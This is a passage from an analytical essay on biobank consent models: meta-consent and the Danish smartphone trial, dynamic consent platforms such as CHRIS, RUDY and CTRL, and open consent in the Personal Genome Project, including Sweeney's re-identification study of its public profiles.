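A working scheme also needs a default for people who never choose. Ploug and Holm's 2017 article does not set one, although the default might well decide the matter for most people. A default of "always" would allow blanket use without people's agreement, and "never" would leave the registries with little data. "Ask each time" would send the most requests to the people who had shown the least interest in them. Broad use under committee review, with a right to object, would probably do the least damage, although these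 safeguards are weaker than consent.

Suppose that the 2006 donor's biobank adopted meta-consent in 2016. She sets her samples to "always", her patient records to "ask rarely" and public research to "always", but chooses to be asked each time about commercial research. These settings conflict over the dementia study, which uses her samples and involves a company. In Ploug and Holm's example, a refusal of commercial research covers all of a person's data, so the stricter setting presumably applies. In 2026 she therefore receives a request that describes the study's aims, the company and the risks. If she agrees, she gives ordinary specific consent, and if she does not reply, the study does not use her blood.

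Under meta-consent, a participant who sets commercial research to "always" hears nothing about individual commercial studies. If she sets it to "never", she also hears nothing, and loses the chance to make an exception for a disease that matters to her. Meta-consent still depends on categories, since someone has to decide whether a university study funded by a company is commercial. But a mistake does less harm than it does on a tiered form. If she has asked to be consulted about commercial studies but not public ones, and the biobank wrongly labels a study commercial, she gets one unnecessary message. The serious mistake is to label a commercial study public, because then nobody asks her.

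### The Danish smartphone test

To find out whether ordinary people could make these choices, Ploug and Holm had a company build a smartphone app. In May 2016 the polling firm TNS Gallup invited 1,000 adults from its Danish panel, chosen to match the population by sex, age and region. Of these, 188 had no suitable phone or tablet, 2 dropped out for other reasons and 407 declined. Of the remaining 403, 305 opened the link and 221 finished, or 22.1% of those invited. They were 118 women and 103 men, aged 51 on average. Their choices differed much more by kind of research than by kind of data:

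| Kind of data or research | Never | Ask each time | Ask rarely | Always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electronic patient record | 0.5% | 40.7% | 17.6% | 41.2% |
| Data from samples | 0.5% | 37.6% | 18.1% | 43.9% |
| Public research | 1.4% | 29.9% | 23.5% | 45.2% |
| Private commercial research | 4.1% | 62.0% | 18.6% | 15.4% |
| Danish research | 1.8% | 35.7% | 24.4% | 38.0% |
| International research | 3.2% | 54.8% | 20.8% | 21.3% |

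Hardly anyone refused outright. "Always" was the most popular setting for public research, but twice as many people wanted specific requests about commercial research as about public research, so a single rule for everyone would have suited few of them. More than three quarters found the choices easy or very easy to understand, and 89% thought it somewhat or absolutely important that Danes should have them.

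The test shows that willing people can use the app, but it shows less about whether they understood it. Ploug and Holm measured only how easy people said the choices were, and they call for future studies to test understanding objectively. The median user spent about four and a half minutes in the app, including 39 seconds on the page where they set modes for four kinds of data. Everyone knew that the choices would have no effect, so some probably answered carelessly. The respondents were also somewhat better educated than other Danes and probably more at ease with technology. A national scheme would also have to account for people like the 779 who were invited but did not finish.

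### Manson's objections

Manson rejected the proposal as a solution for biobanks, and a series of replies followed. In *The ethics of biobanking*, he calls "meta-consent" a misnomer and prefers "consent à la carte". He is right, and the problem is not only the name. A person who sets commercial research to "always" is choosing blanket consent from a menu, not consenting to a consent. If blanket consent is invalid when it is the only option, adding three others does not obviously make it valid. Ploug and Holm admit that their model would have a serious problem if broad and blanket consent could not be informed. They answer that general information about future research can be enough, and that anyone who wants more can choose to receive specific requests. The menu does show that a person did not give wide permission merely because she had no other option, but she still has to understand what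 "always" covers.

Manson's main objection is that biobanks have no duty to offer the menu. In *The case against meta-consent*, Manson (2020) calls it permissible but burdensome and "ethically omissible", and sees no ethical reason for funders to pay for it. Ploug and Holm reply in *The Biobank Consent Debate* that his case for the moral acceptability of broad consent rests on an analogy that misrepresents how biobank research works. They add that their model suits such research better and gives people autonomous choice.

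Manson's argument is the stronger one for a well-run biobank that people choose to join, if its broad consent is valid. It is much weaker for hospital records, which exist because patients fell ill. When the app was tested, Danish law allowed research on anonymised records without consent or ethics review, so meta-consent would have given Danes a say they did not have. Manson acknowledges in *The Biobank Consent Debate against meta consent* that the framework also covers such records, but he leaves that use aside.

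In their second reply, *The 'Expiry Problem' of broad consent for biobank research*, Ploug and Holm argue that Manson's cost calculation is incomplete and that a national consent platform avoids his objections about cost and burden. That is plausible for Denmark, where everyone has an identification number and citizens already have to keep an official electronic mailbox, so one system could serve every study. Manson's objection still holds for a single biobank in a country without either, which would have to build its own system and find its own donors. Even in Denmark, where messages would be cheap, people would still spend time answering them, and researchers would still lose data when people didn't answer.

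The last dispute is over whether broad consent "expires", as Ploug and Holm argue, when methods, purposes, types of data and governance change. This is a real problem, as the dementia study suggests. But Manson replies that meta-consent offers broad consent as one of its options. If broad consent expires, so does the choice of everyone who selected it, and the scheme has to keep going back to them. It then becomes much like dynamic consent, only more expensive. Manson is right about the logic, but the practical difference may be larger than he allows, because a reminder to check one's settings every few years demands less than a message about every new use. The reminder works only if people open it, however, and someone who set everything to "always" has little reason to do so.

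### What people say they prefer

Researchers have asked people in many countries which consent model they would choose, and the answers vary with the options offered. Garrison, Sathe and colleagues (2016) reviewed 48 studies in *A systematic literature review of individuals' perspectives on broad consent and data sharing in the United States*. Many participants objected to broad consent, but they often preferred it to tiered or study-specific consent, especially when it was the only option, when samples were de-identified, or when researchers had explained how the biobank worked and addressed privacy. People were less willing to share data when drug companies had access.

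*Public attitudes toward consent and data sharing in biobank research* (Sanderson, Brothers et al., 2017) reports an experiment that randomly assigned people from 11 US healthcare systems to one of three hypothetical biobanks. The first used tiered consent and controlled data access, the second broad consent and controlled access, and the third broad consent and open data sharing. The researchers expected stricter terms to attract more people. Of the 13,000 who responded, about 66% (after weighting to match the population) said they would take part, and the three groups did not differ. Most surveys instead ask respondents which consent model they prefer, and people who prefer having choices may still join without them. The finding is reassuring about recruitment, but only about one in six of those invited responded, and they were not deciding whether to join a real biobank.

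Results from more recent studies are less uniform. Walkowiak (2024) surveyed 548 Polish cancer patients and found that 93.1% would donate leftover tissue, but most wanted one-time or study-specific consent rather than blanket consent. The news report *Cancer Patients and Caregivers Back Biobank Research but Still Want Paper* (2026) describes a survey of 965 cancer patients and caregivers in Türkiye that found strong support for research on samples. Most respondents favoured broad consent but still wanted written documentation of their permission. These preferences are compatible, since the document lets a donor hold the biobank to the terms.

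The German study suggests that a questionnaire would record many people as supporters of broad consent despite their reservations about it. Van Gils-Schmidt and colleagues interviewed 13 members and 9 leaders of patient organisations, most of them concerned with rare or chronic diseases. Twelve spoke positively about broad consent, often because research on rare diseases needs every record it can get or because they wanted to give something back. On closer questioning, much of this support was for sharing data under good rules. The interviewees criticised broad consent itself for its lack of a stated research aim, the little information it provides and its long duration. One wanted people who give up data permanently to learn which project it ends up in.

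*Biobank consent preferences and implications for a mixed consent model* (Ogunrin, 2026) reports interviews with 30 biomedical researchers and 4 community elders, and focus groups with 50 residents, in a semi-urban Yoruba community in Nigeria. Ogunrin did not describe the consent models in advance, so that participants could state their preferences in their own words. Twelve researchers preferred blanket consent, and nine or ten preferred broad consent (the article gives both figures). Older residents also preferred blanket consent, while those aged 18 to 30 wanted researchers to ask them again. The elders expected the community to prefer tiered consent, which neither age group chose. The sample is too small and hand-picked to show how common each view is, but it does show that leaders can misjudge the people they speak for, and that a biobank that follows the majority of older donors may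 lose younger ones. Ogunrin recommends a mixed model, close to meta-consent, in which participants choose a form of consent at each stage and can change it later.

### Why a preference does not make a consent valid

Defenders of broad consent often cite such surveys. The results are evidence against the suspicion that researchers invented broad consent purely for their own convenience, and they help a biobank choose a sensible default. But a survey records which procedure people would like, while the validity of consent depends on whether a particular person, knowing enough, gave permission for a particular use. If 70% of a population favours broad consent, the other 30% have not thereby agreed to anything, and each of the 70% must still be asked for their own consent.

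A signature may be weak evidence of what the signer considered. *High Patient Willingness to Grant Broad Consent for Real-World Data Use* reports that staff at one rheumatology clinic gave a broad consent form to 390 consecutive outpatients between July 2023 and May 2024, and 292 (74.9%) signed it. Only 2 of the 291 whose consent remained in force asked anything about its content or technical details. The form may have been clear, but those who refused had not read it, and gave reasons such as lack of time. *‘A No‐Brainer, but Not a Simple Decision’* gives similar grounds for caution. In its interviews, patients who had rare tumours of the skull and spine generally supported donating tissue, but also described shock at the diagnosis, too much information at once and a blurred memory of what had happened.

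A person can prefer not to know the details, and meta-consent respects that by letting her choose "always". Her choice has an authority over her data that no majority has, but it must still meet the conditions that apply to any other wide permission. A donor who picks "always" because it sounds friendly and ends the questions has expressed a preference but may not have understood enough to consent.

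## Dynamic consent platforms and the burden of asking again

A donor who chooses "always" may later change their mind but leave the setting in place. Supporters of dynamic consent want to prevent this by letting donors revise their permission on a digital platform. The platform messages donors when there is a new study or a new rule, whereas the time limit that Rothstein and colleagues propose would prompt a message after a fixed period.

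### From EnCoRe to a general model

The dynamic consent model came out of EnCoRe (Ensuring Consent and Revocation), a UK project that ran from June 2008 to April 2012 and worked with three biobanks in Oxford. A paper consent form stays in a file while the samples and data it covers go to other laboratories, which may know little about what the donor agreed to. EnCoRe's researchers built a prototype interface for setting and changing permissions. *Patient Perspectives on Sharing Anonymized Personal Health Data Using a Digital System* explains that the system bound each patient's information to a record of those permissions.

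*Dynamic consent* (Kaye, Whitley and colleagues, 2014) turned the project into a general proposal. Through a personal web page, a participant could give broad consent, ask researchers to approach her about each study, or set different rules for different types of research. She could also pause contact, for instance when a chronic illness got worse. Researchers could reach donors cheaply and ask them directly when a study fell outside the original consent. At present, an ethics committee often has to decide on the donors' behalf.

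These options overlap with meta-consent, but Kaye and her co-authors add continuing contact. The name "dynamic consent" has since come to cover two things. In *Dynamic consent*, Bruns and Winkler (2024) distinguish the technology, which can support any form of consent, from a stricter model in which researchers ask every donor about every new study. Most platforms with published results use the technology without following the stricter model.

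### How a platform works

If the biobank holding the 2006 donor's blood had opened a platform in 2016, it would first have had to verify who was logging in, since anyone with her password could read her results or permit uses she had refused. At the Malta Biobank, which runs the web portal Dwarna, the biobank manager first explains the scheme to the donor in person. She then signs a form, gives a sample, and receives a pseudonym as her username and a random password by email (Mamo, Martin and colleagues, 2019, *Dwarna*). RUDY, a UK study of rare diseases of the bones, joints and blood vessels, recruits people who live far apart, so they register online and a researcher then goes through the consent with them by telephone. The team also asks each participant's doctor to confirm the diagnosis, but doctors replied to only about 20% of these requests (Javaid, Forestier-Zhang and colleagues, 2016,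 *The RUDY study platform*).

The Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol study (CHRIS), which covers a rural district of northern Italy, has used dynamic consent since it began in 2011. Participants receive a brochure at home and watch a nine-minute film at the study centre, as *The Cooperative Health Research in South Tyrol (CHRIS) study* explains. They then answer twelve on-screen questions, which Mascalzoni, Melotti and colleagues (2022) list in *Ten years of dynamic consent in the CHRIS study*. Participants must accept some terms to join, such as storage in the biobank. They can decide whether CHRIS may share their data, contact them again or tell them about individual results, and what should happen to their samples if they die or lose the capacity to decide. They consent to research in broad fields (heart disease, neurology, metabolism and cancer) rather than choosing individual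 studies, but the rules on access and oversight are specific.

When the dementia team applies in 2026, the software looks up the donor's settings. It may include her, leave her out or send her a message. The message may ask her permission, in which case her blood can't be used until she answers, or it may only notify her. CTRL (pronounced "control"), a web application run by the research network Australian Genomics, emails participants who have asked to be notified when Australian Genomics shares their data with another project. They can then log in and narrow their permissions, but the change applies only to later sharing.

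Each new request for consent requires a response from the donor. Dwarna gives each study its own page, with the researchers' names and aims, and a donor must pass a short quiz on what she is agreeing to and her rights before she can consent. Most consent forms record a signature without testing whether the person understood what they signed, and the quiz addresses that weakness. But Dwarna also requires the quiz before a donor can withdraw consent from a study, and someone who wants to leave should not have to pass a test first.

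The biobank then has to enforce her answer. This is fairly simple for material in its freezers or on its servers, because staff can check her settings before each release. Copies already sent elsewhere are harder to control. Kaye and colleagues propose "sticky policies", machine-readable rules cryptographically attached to the data, so that a laboratory receiving the data also receives the donor's conditions. They would add homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, so that researchers could obtain a result without seeing her record. Such methods help only if every recipient uses compatible software. Once a laboratory has a readable copy, or a model trained on it, changing her settings cannot retrieve either one.

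The same limit applies to withdrawal. A RUDY participant who withdraws permission for one kind of use stops further research of that kind, but the team does not destroy the sample, and data it has already anonymised stay in use. Dwarna lets donors ask for destruction of their samples and data, though results from completed processing remain. It also keeps a permanent log of consent changes on a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter. This conflicts with the European right to have personal data erased. Mamo and colleagues resolve the conflict by putting only random identifiers, study numbers and yes-or-no answers on the chain, and keeping the link to the person in a separate database that the biobank can edit.

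### What participants have done

Dwarna was a prototype when Mamo and colleagues described it, so their account is evidence about its design more than its use. The other three platforms have published figures on enrolment and how often people changed their choices.

| | CHRIS | CTRL | RUDY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrolled | 13,393 between 2011 and 2018 | 91 of about 600 people in a heart study | 566 by January 2017 |
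| Logged in more than once | No figure given | 19 of 86 users tracked | No figure given |
| Changed a choice | 22 | None | 2 of the first 380 |
| Response to something new | 77% and 86% took part in two sub-studies | None of 50 people logged in after notice of data sharing | Re-consent finished in two weeks, response rate not given |
| If a person is silent | Earlier choices stand | Earlier choices stand | A new option stays at "no" |

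CHRIS aimed to recruit 10,000 participants. Of those enrolled, 99.7% agreed to further contact, and 98.6% agreed to share coded data through scientific databases. About one in 600 (22 people) later changed their minds. The most common changes were to whether they wanted to hear about relevant health findings (14 changes) and to what should happen after death or incapacity (8). People made these changes between one day and more than five years after the original consent, with a median of 18 days. Such early changes look like second thoughts about signing, since little in the research programme could have altered in under three weeks.

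CTRL's results are less flattering, but they are the most informative because *Evaluation of CTRL* (Haas, Madelli and colleagues, 2023) tracked what people did on the site. Staff offered CTRL to 226 patients and relatives when they joined the heart study. Sixty-six declined outright and 35 registered. The team later emailed 353 people who had never heard of it. The first email brought 35 registrations and a reminder brought 14 more, leaving 304 people (86%) unregistered. Registration was optional and everyone had already consented on another form, so these figures measure interest in the platform, not willingness to take part in research.

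Of those who did register, about 82% allowed universities to use their samples and data, and 45% allowed companies to do so. Fifty-eight of the 91 wanted to know every time the network shared their information. By the time of the evaluation, Australian Genomics had emailed 50 of them about sharing, five of them twice, and none had logged back in. Most had visited only once, to enter their preferences. One person had opened the news page, and the average time users spent on the introductory page was shorter than its video.

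RUDY is closer to a best case. Its participants have diseases that few doctors understand, and a forum of 21 patients helps run the study. Even so, Javaid and colleagues counted only one withdrawal and two changes of consent among the first 380 people, and both changes permitted more research. Participants filled in 57% of the questionnaires sent at the start. Six months later the rate was 70%, but only people who had completed at least one questionnaire received the second round.

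RUDY also used its platform to re-consent people after a change of rules, when it began to recruit unaffected relatives. Participants received an email pointing to a new section of their consent page. The process took two weeks, and *The RUDY study* (Teare, Hogg and colleagues, 2017) estimates that letters and signed forms would have taken about six months. This shows how quickly a team can ask everybody, but without a response rate it does not show how many people answered.

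The low numbers of changes have two plausible explanations. People may be content with their choices, as the CHRIS team's survey suggests, since participants valued being able to change them even though few did. Or they may have forgotten the website. *Adding dynamic consent to a longitudinal cohort study* quotes research on biobank donors that found preferences recorded at the first consent "do not dependably predict long term opinions". If opinions change but settings do not, a platform's records go out of date just as ticked boxes on paper do. Each explanation is probably true of some people, and login data cannot distinguish between them.

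### What asking costs

CHRIS and CTRL have asked their participants rather little. A biobank that asked about every study would impose a different burden. Suppose that it had 500,000 donors, sent each of them ten requests a year, and took two minutes of their time with each request:

500,000 × 10 × 2 minutes = 10,000,000 minutes, or about 167,000 hours a year.

That is roughly as much time as a hundred full-time employees work in a year, and all of it is unpaid. It comes to only 20 minutes per donor, which many people would happily give, but the burden grows with the number of studies. At a thousand requests a year, each donor would spend 33 hours on them, and people learn to dismiss a message that arrives about three times a day.

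Some donors will not reply, whatever the number. If 10% fail to answer each request, and the biobank treats silence as refusal and removes them for good, the share left after five requests is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59, or 59%.

The biobank would have lost about 205,000 people, most of whom never refused. The loss would be smaller if the same people ignored every message, and smaller still if a missed request excluded a donor from only one study. But a 10% non-response rate may be optimistic. Even in South Tyrol, where the study had close ties to local doctors, 14% and 23% did not take part in the two sub-studies, though an unknown share of those people refused.

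Donors who stop answering also differ from those who continue. Suppose that one donor in ten is in the early stages of dementia, and that these donors miss 20% of requests while the others miss 10%. After five requests, 33% of the first group and 59% of the second are still in the collection, and the share of donors with early dementia has fallen from 10% to just under 6%. Researchers who used this collection to estimate how common the disease is would get a figure that is far too low, and a team training a prediction model would have lost two thirds of the cases it most needed. They could adjust for age or education, which the biobank recorded at the start, but not for a decline that no doctor had yet diagnosed.

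If the biobank instead treats silence as permission, it keeps the sample intact but cannot tell a contented donor from one who no longer uses the email address on file. RUDY sets each new option to "no", while CTRL leaves earlier choices in place. Both rules have merit, and the most defensible policy seems to be a mixture in which silence preserves the old permission for uses that clearly fall within it and counts as refusal for anything outside. Someone still has to decide which uses fall outside. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks*, which discusses a genetic biobank for athletes, raises the same question of how different a new use must be before researchers have to ask again.

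### The objection that people do not want to be asked

In a 2013 article on broad and dynamic consent, Steinsbekk, Myskja and Solberg asked whether passive participation is an ethical problem. They thought that under dynamic consent people would be asked to agree "over and over again" to both serious and trivial developments. Some donors prefer to give once and leave the rest to others, and constant requests fail to respect that preference. The requests might also cause consent fatigue, in which people click without thinking and their agreement means less. They also doubted that donors would gain much by choosing between studies that differ only in small details.

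UK Biobank's participants have since provided some evidence for this view. The biobank wanted access to tissue that hospitals keep after biopsies and similar procedures. Participants had agreed to let it use their medical records, but the form did not mention tissue. In an internal survey, about half of respondents had not realised that their records might include tissue. The Human Tissue Authority, which regulates such material, thought that further consent might be necessary, which would have meant contacting half a million people. Thompson, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *The research relationship*, held 12 focus groups with 94 participants to ask what they thought.

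Nearly all of them wanted UK Biobank to go ahead without asking. They felt they had already agreed to the use of their whole record, even if they could not remember doing so, and they regarded decisions about research as the biobank's job. One predicted that if it asked every time, "people will get bored and just go yeah it's OK". Others feared that participants would leave because of the inconvenience rather than any objection. The groups probably attracted the more committed members of the cohort, since someone who had grown uneasy about UK Biobank is unlikely to have travelled to a meeting about it, and 90 of the 94 were white. By contrast, *A GDPR-Compliant Dynamic Consent Mobile Application* mentions a Michigan pilot in which 187 testers showed a strong preference for active engagement, though people who agree to test a consent website are unlikely to be typical either.

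Defenders of dynamic consent reply that nobody has to take part actively and that fatigue has not appeared. Kaye and colleagues say that the platform works alongside broad consent, so a person can give a broad permission, turn off the messages and return later if she changes her mind. This answers the complaint about passive donors, provided that the platform does not require them to respond. Mascalzoni and colleagues conclude from ten years of CHRIS that fatigue does not arise when a study applies the model properly. Haas and colleagues also observed no fatigue, noting that more than 90% of registered users completed every step and that nobody logged in to turn off the notices.

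The second reply is weak. CHRIS avoided repeated requests by asking for consent to broad fields of research, and CTRL sent most of its notified users a single email, so neither tested what happens when people receive many requests. CTRL's users ignored the message, but people who are tired of requests do that too. The evidence therefore fits a milder conclusion, that people tolerate dynamic consent when they rarely receive requests.

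### Bruns and Winkler's objection

Bruns and Winkler ask whether dynamic consent, in the strict sense of a request for each study, respects donors' autonomy better than broad consent does, leaving aside the practical burden. They consider two arguments that it does, one about information and one about control, and reject both.

According to the argument about information, broad consent leaves donors knowing too little to consent. Bruns and Winkler point out that if this were true, a biobank would have to refuse broad consent even from a donor who wanted to give it, and dynamic consent would be obligatory. They quote Johnsson and Eriksson, who object that unrequested information can violate people's integrity "in the name of empowerment". Donors who want more detail don't need a different form of consent, because the biobank can tell them about every study and let them withdraw if they dislike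 what they read.

This is a good argument and it narrows the dispute a great deal, but under ordinary broad consent, withdrawal often means leaving the biobank altogether. A donor who objects to one commercial study must then accept it or stop contributing to all the others. Kaye and colleagues proposed more selective withdrawal for this reason. If the biobank announces each study in advance and lets donors decline it individually, informing them differs from asking them only in what happens to those who do not reply. Because few people respond, that difference determines whether most donors are included.

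Bruns and Winkler dispute the argument about control with the example of an invented donor, Melvin, who allows one study to use his genetic data and refuses another. He may have chosen on a whim, by pressing the wrong button, or out of unconscious bias against the woman leading the second study. Following O'Neill, they hold that only choices that reflect some thought are autonomous. Dynamic consent gives every click equal force, but they see no moral obligation to restrict Melvin's data to studies led by men. They add that many good reasons for wanting a say, such as the neglect of women's health, concern the direction of medicine as a whole. Individual consent is a poor way to change that direction because it gives people authority only over their own affairs.

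The point about the direction of medicine is persuasive, but the objection based on Melvin also applies to other forms of consent. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, even for a foolish reason, because a person who had to justify a refusal would not really be free to refuse. Under broad consent, too, Melvin could withdraw from a biobank because a woman runs it. Bruns and Winkler recognise that O'Neill's point is a problem for informed consent in general, so it is a weak objection to dynamic consent in particular.

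A more modest version of their objection holds. As Manson argued against meta-consent, a biobank has no duty to offer every choice a donor might like to make, so it need not let donors sort studies by the investigator's sex, and it could leave investigators' names off its requests. But if it asks Melvin whether it may use his data in a particular study, it has to accept his answer.

### Who is still not asked

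Asking again solves the problem of unknown uses for a donor who reads the request and replies. If the woman who signed in 2006 learns in 2026 what the dementia team plans, who is funding it and what could go wrong, and then agrees, she has given specific consent to that study, and the team no longer has to rely on her old signature. Even a platform that only sends news helps somewhat, because it may prompt her to use her right to withdraw.

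If a donor does not reply to a new request, the biobank must exclude her or rely on what she signed, which is justified only if that broad permission was valid. Donors who have died cannot reply at all. CHRIS sensibly asked participants for broad consent to cover this in advance, and 86% said that research could continue after their death or incapacity within the limits of their consent.

A platform also leaves the biobank with much of the control. Its managers write the options, and they or a committee decide which changes need a new request. The donor has to trust them to describe a study fairly and to stop using her data when she says so. Her answer also covers only the use described in the request. The donor who agrees to the dementia study in 2026 has agreed to the training of a model. If the drug company later wants to use that model for something else, she may know no more about that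 use than she knew about the dementia study in 2006.

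## Open consent in the Personal Genome Project

Open consent does not try to control unforeseen uses. The Personal Genome Project, which the Harvard geneticist George Church founded in 2005, publishes volunteers' genomes and health information on a public website. The project cannot ask participants about later studies because it does not know who has downloaded their data. So before they join, it tells them that it does not promise privacy and requires them to pass an exam on what that means.

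### Why the project promises no privacy

Church set out the reasoning in 2008 with the ethicists Jeantine Lunshof and Ruth Chadwick and the lawyer Daniel Vorhaus. They argued roughly as follows:

1. A genome identifies a person at least as surely as her name does. Anyone who holds another sample of her DNA, or a close relative's, can match the two.
2. Genomes are most useful when researchers link them to health records and share both, and every link or copy gives somebody another way to work out whose they are.
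3. Researchers therefore cannot guarantee that a donor will stay anonymous.
4. A donor who agrees because she believes such a guarantee has agreed on a false basis, so her consent may not be valid.
5. Researchers should therefore tell donors that other people may identify them and that nobody can foresee every use.

Investigators had already identified the Mafia boss Bernardo Provenzano through his brother's DNA, and an anonymous sperm donor had been traced by his child. But HapMap, an international project to catalogue human genetic variation, was still telling people who gave it samples that it would be "very hard for anyone to learn anything about you personally".

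The argument counts against promising perfect secrecy, but it gives no reason to publish the data. A hospital that cannot guarantee a patient will escape infection should tell her so and still keep its operating theatres clean. Lunshof and her co-authors partly accept this, since they expect that the practical course elsewhere will be to protect data as well as possible while admitting the limits. The project's separate reason for publishing is that scientists everywhere can use and check open data.

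The harm of being identified also depends on the law. In the late 1990s, when the Human Genome Project promised its donors anonymity, people had few legal protections for their genetic information, according to *Ethics choices during the Human Genome Project reflected their policy world*. The United States has since passed several protections, including a 2008 law against genetic discrimination that covers health insurance but not life insurance.

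### Enrolment and the exam

A volunteer joins online, in the order that the Harvard Personal Genome Project's *How it Works* gives:

1. She signs a short consent to screening and opens an account.
2. She answers questions about her age, her citizenship and her preferences on publishing her data.
3. She takes the entrance exam.
4. She reads the full consent form, submits her screening results and, if the project invites her to continue, signs the form.
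5. She names proxies, who will make decisions about her data and cells if she dies or loses the capacity to decide.
6. She confirms her identity and applies, and the project accepts her, rejects her or puts her on a waiting list.

In *study guide*, Ball (2012) divides the exam material into six modules, from research ethics and basic genetics to the risks of making one's data public. A volunteer must answer every question correctly but can repeat a module until she does. One question in *pgp exam questions*, from PGP-UK, the project's British branch, asks whether taking part is required by law, voluntary, or automatic for anyone who passes. Another asks for the ethical principles of the Belmont Report, a US statement on research with human subjects. A person could get that question wrong and still understand the risks.

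More people stop at the exam than at the consent form. *Harvard Personal Genome Project* (Ball, Bobe and colleagues, 2014) reports that 2,294 accounts were opened between June 2012 and December 2013. Half (1,143) led to enrolment, and 674 stopped at the exam. Of those who passed, 90% signed the consent form. Some of the 674 probably learned from the study guide that they did not want to join, which is what the exam is for. Others may have been put off by the genetics. About 41% of accounts had led to enrolment before staff rewrote the exam in spring 2012 to make it easier and more educational. The rise to 50% is consistent with the rewrite having helped, although other things may also have changed.

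### What participants accept

The Personal Genome Project's *PGP Consent Form* (2016) is 24 pages long and lists risks involving family first. Published data may show that a participant's father is not her biological father, or lead a stranger to claim that she is his child. Employers and insurers might use the data against her, whether or not the law allows it. Someone could use her public genome to identify her in a confidential study that she joined elsewhere, alter her data and republish it to suggest a disease she does not have, or make synthetic DNA from her sequence and plant it at a crime scene. Researchers may grow her cells in mice or mix them with animal cells, and a third party might one day use them for cloning.

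Some of these risks sound far-fetched, especially the planted DNA. But the list also includes a correct or mistaken link between a participant's family and an unsolved crime, and police forces now search genetic databases for such links. The list's weakness is that it gives no probabilities. Readers have to work out for themselves that trouble with a life insurer is more likely than a forged crime scene, and the far-fetched risks may lead them to dismiss the ordinary ones.

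After the project sequences her genome, the participant receives the data privately, usually with a preliminary report on variants that may matter. She then has 31 days to withdraw. If she does nothing, the project publishes. On RUDY's platform silence counts as a refusal, but here it leads to a release that nobody can fully reverse:

| | What the project does if she withdraws | What it cannot do |
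|---|---|---|
| Sequence data not yet published | Keeps them off the public website | Rule out a leak in the meantime |
| Published genome and health data | Deletes them from its website within six months and asks formal partners to do the same | Find or delete copies that others have downloaded |
| Samples and living cell lines | Takes reasonable steps to destroy its own and asks partner biobanks to destroy theirs | Recall cells already sent to laboratories |

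Every three months, the project asks participants whether anything good or bad has happened to them or their relatives because they took part. It deactivates the account of anyone who answers fewer than three times in a year.

### Putting names to the profiles

Profiles on the website carry a code instead of a name, though participants may add their names. In *Identifying Participants in the Personal Genome Project by Name*, Sweeney, Abu and Winn (2013) tested how well the code concealed participants' identities. They copied all 1,130 public profiles in September 2011 and found that 579 included a full date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code (the US postcode).

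ZIP code, birth date and sex together can often identify a person. Suppose a ZIP code has 10,000 residents aged up to 80. There are about 58,000 combinations of sex and birth date (2 × 365 × 80), so if birthdays were spread evenly, about 84% of residents would have a combination that no other resident shares. A voter list gives the same three facts next to a name. If only one man on the list was born on a certain day in 1961 and lives in that ZIP code, the matching profile is almost certainly his.

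Sweeney and her students bought a sample of voter registrations, which they estimated to cover 72% of voters, and also searched a public records website. Their third source was the participants' own uploads. Many DNA files came compressed, and when the researchers unpacked them, some had the participant's name in the filename. Staff at the Personal Genome Project then checked the results:

| Source | Names found | Share of the 579 profiles | Correct |
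|---|---|---|---|
| Voter registrations | 130 | 22% | 93% |
| Public records website | 156 | 27% | 87% |
| Names in uploaded files | 103 | 18% | 82% |
| All three combined | 241 | 42% | 84%, or 97% allowing for nicknames |

The correct names amount to roughly a fifth of all 1,130 profiles. Identifying these participants required no DNA. Publishing only a year of birth and a shorter ZIP code would have prevented most of the identifications with little loss to research, but the project's system did not let participants edit the birth date. Sweeney and colleagues therefore built a tool for editing the health record file and a website where anyone can check how unusual their combination of such details is. The project had been honest about the risk but had left an avoidable one in place, which is a danger with any policy that puts the risk on the participant.

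Better editing would not have refuted the larger claim that genomes cannot be anonymous. Earlier in 2013, another team had used genealogy websites to infer surnames from Y-chromosome data and re-identified dozens of supposedly anonymous genomes. Journalists have since identified a participant in UK Biobank.

Ball and colleagues report that nobody left the Personal Genome Project because of the two studies, and they take this as proof that participants had understood what they agreed to. It is some evidence of that, but leaving would not have undone anyone's identification, so dismayed participants had little to gain by it. Ball and colleagues worried more about donors to other studies, who had been promised privacy, because US rules do not require ethics review of attempts to re-identify people from public data.

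### Who joined, and why

By the end of 2013 the project had 3,181 participants, and 26 had withdrawn since online enrolment began in 2010. Of the nine who gave reasons, five had developed worries about privacy after joining, and four were frustrated by the delays and requirements. None of the 185 people who had published their whole genome, or all of its protein-coding parts, had withdrawn.

Researchers at the Silent Spring Institute, a US research organisation, interviewed 34 participants about why they had joined despite the risks. According to the institute's *Participants in Personal Genome Project weigh the risks and benefits of sharing* (2016), nearly all wanted to advance science. They saw themselves as explorers and also hoped to learn about their own health. They could readily discuss the risks, including the loss of privacy, and accepted them. The institute concluded that full disclosure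 could encourage people to take part in research rather than deter them. Its sample can't show that, because it included only people who had joined and not those whom disclosure had deterred.

Most of the 34 were white and well educated. The project's first ten volunteers were even more unusual, because Harvard's ethics committee had required them to have a master's degree in genetics or the equivalent. The exam introduced later is less demanding, but it still favours people who enjoy genetics and have spare time. These people are the most likely to understand what they are signing, and many of them would also suffer less from a breach of privacy than someone in insecure work.

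*Revisiting Respect for Persons in Genomic Research* treats the return of data to participants and the annual meeting as reciprocity for the risks they run. One participant, a journalist, learned he had a mutation and saw a doctor, who found an unexpectedly high platelet count. He now takes low-dose aspirin. Another learned that she had a variant reported to cause a dangerous heart rhythm, but when she was examined, she turned out not to have the disease.

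People outside this group are less certain about open release. *Open Access Data Sharing in Genomic Research* describes a randomised trial of consent with 323 participants in genomic research, of whom 84% first agreed to public release. After researchers had explained every option, including a database open only to approved scientists, 53% still chose public release. At a Texas cancer biobank, where public release was optional, 63% of 194 patients agreed to it. Most participants agreed in each case, but the fall from 84% to 53% suggests that many people accept public release only until they hear of a more protective option. The Personal Genome Project has no such option, so those people have to accept publication or stay out.

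### The British project and the present state of both

The Personal Genome Project UK (PGP-UK) is one of several national projects on the Harvard model. Volunteers must be at least 21, compared with 18 at Harvard. PGP-UK says enrolment takes around an hour, though the shortest times it lists for each step add up to nearly two hours. Participants have a month before their genome report becomes public. The project began with a pilot of ten people. It also introduced "Genome Donation", which lets people openly release genome data that had been restricted, and had received three donations when it published the pilot in *Personal Genome Project UK (PGP-UK)*. By 2019 it had enrolled 1,100 people and sequenced over a hundred, according to *The Personal Genome Project-UK, an open access resource of human multi-omics data*.

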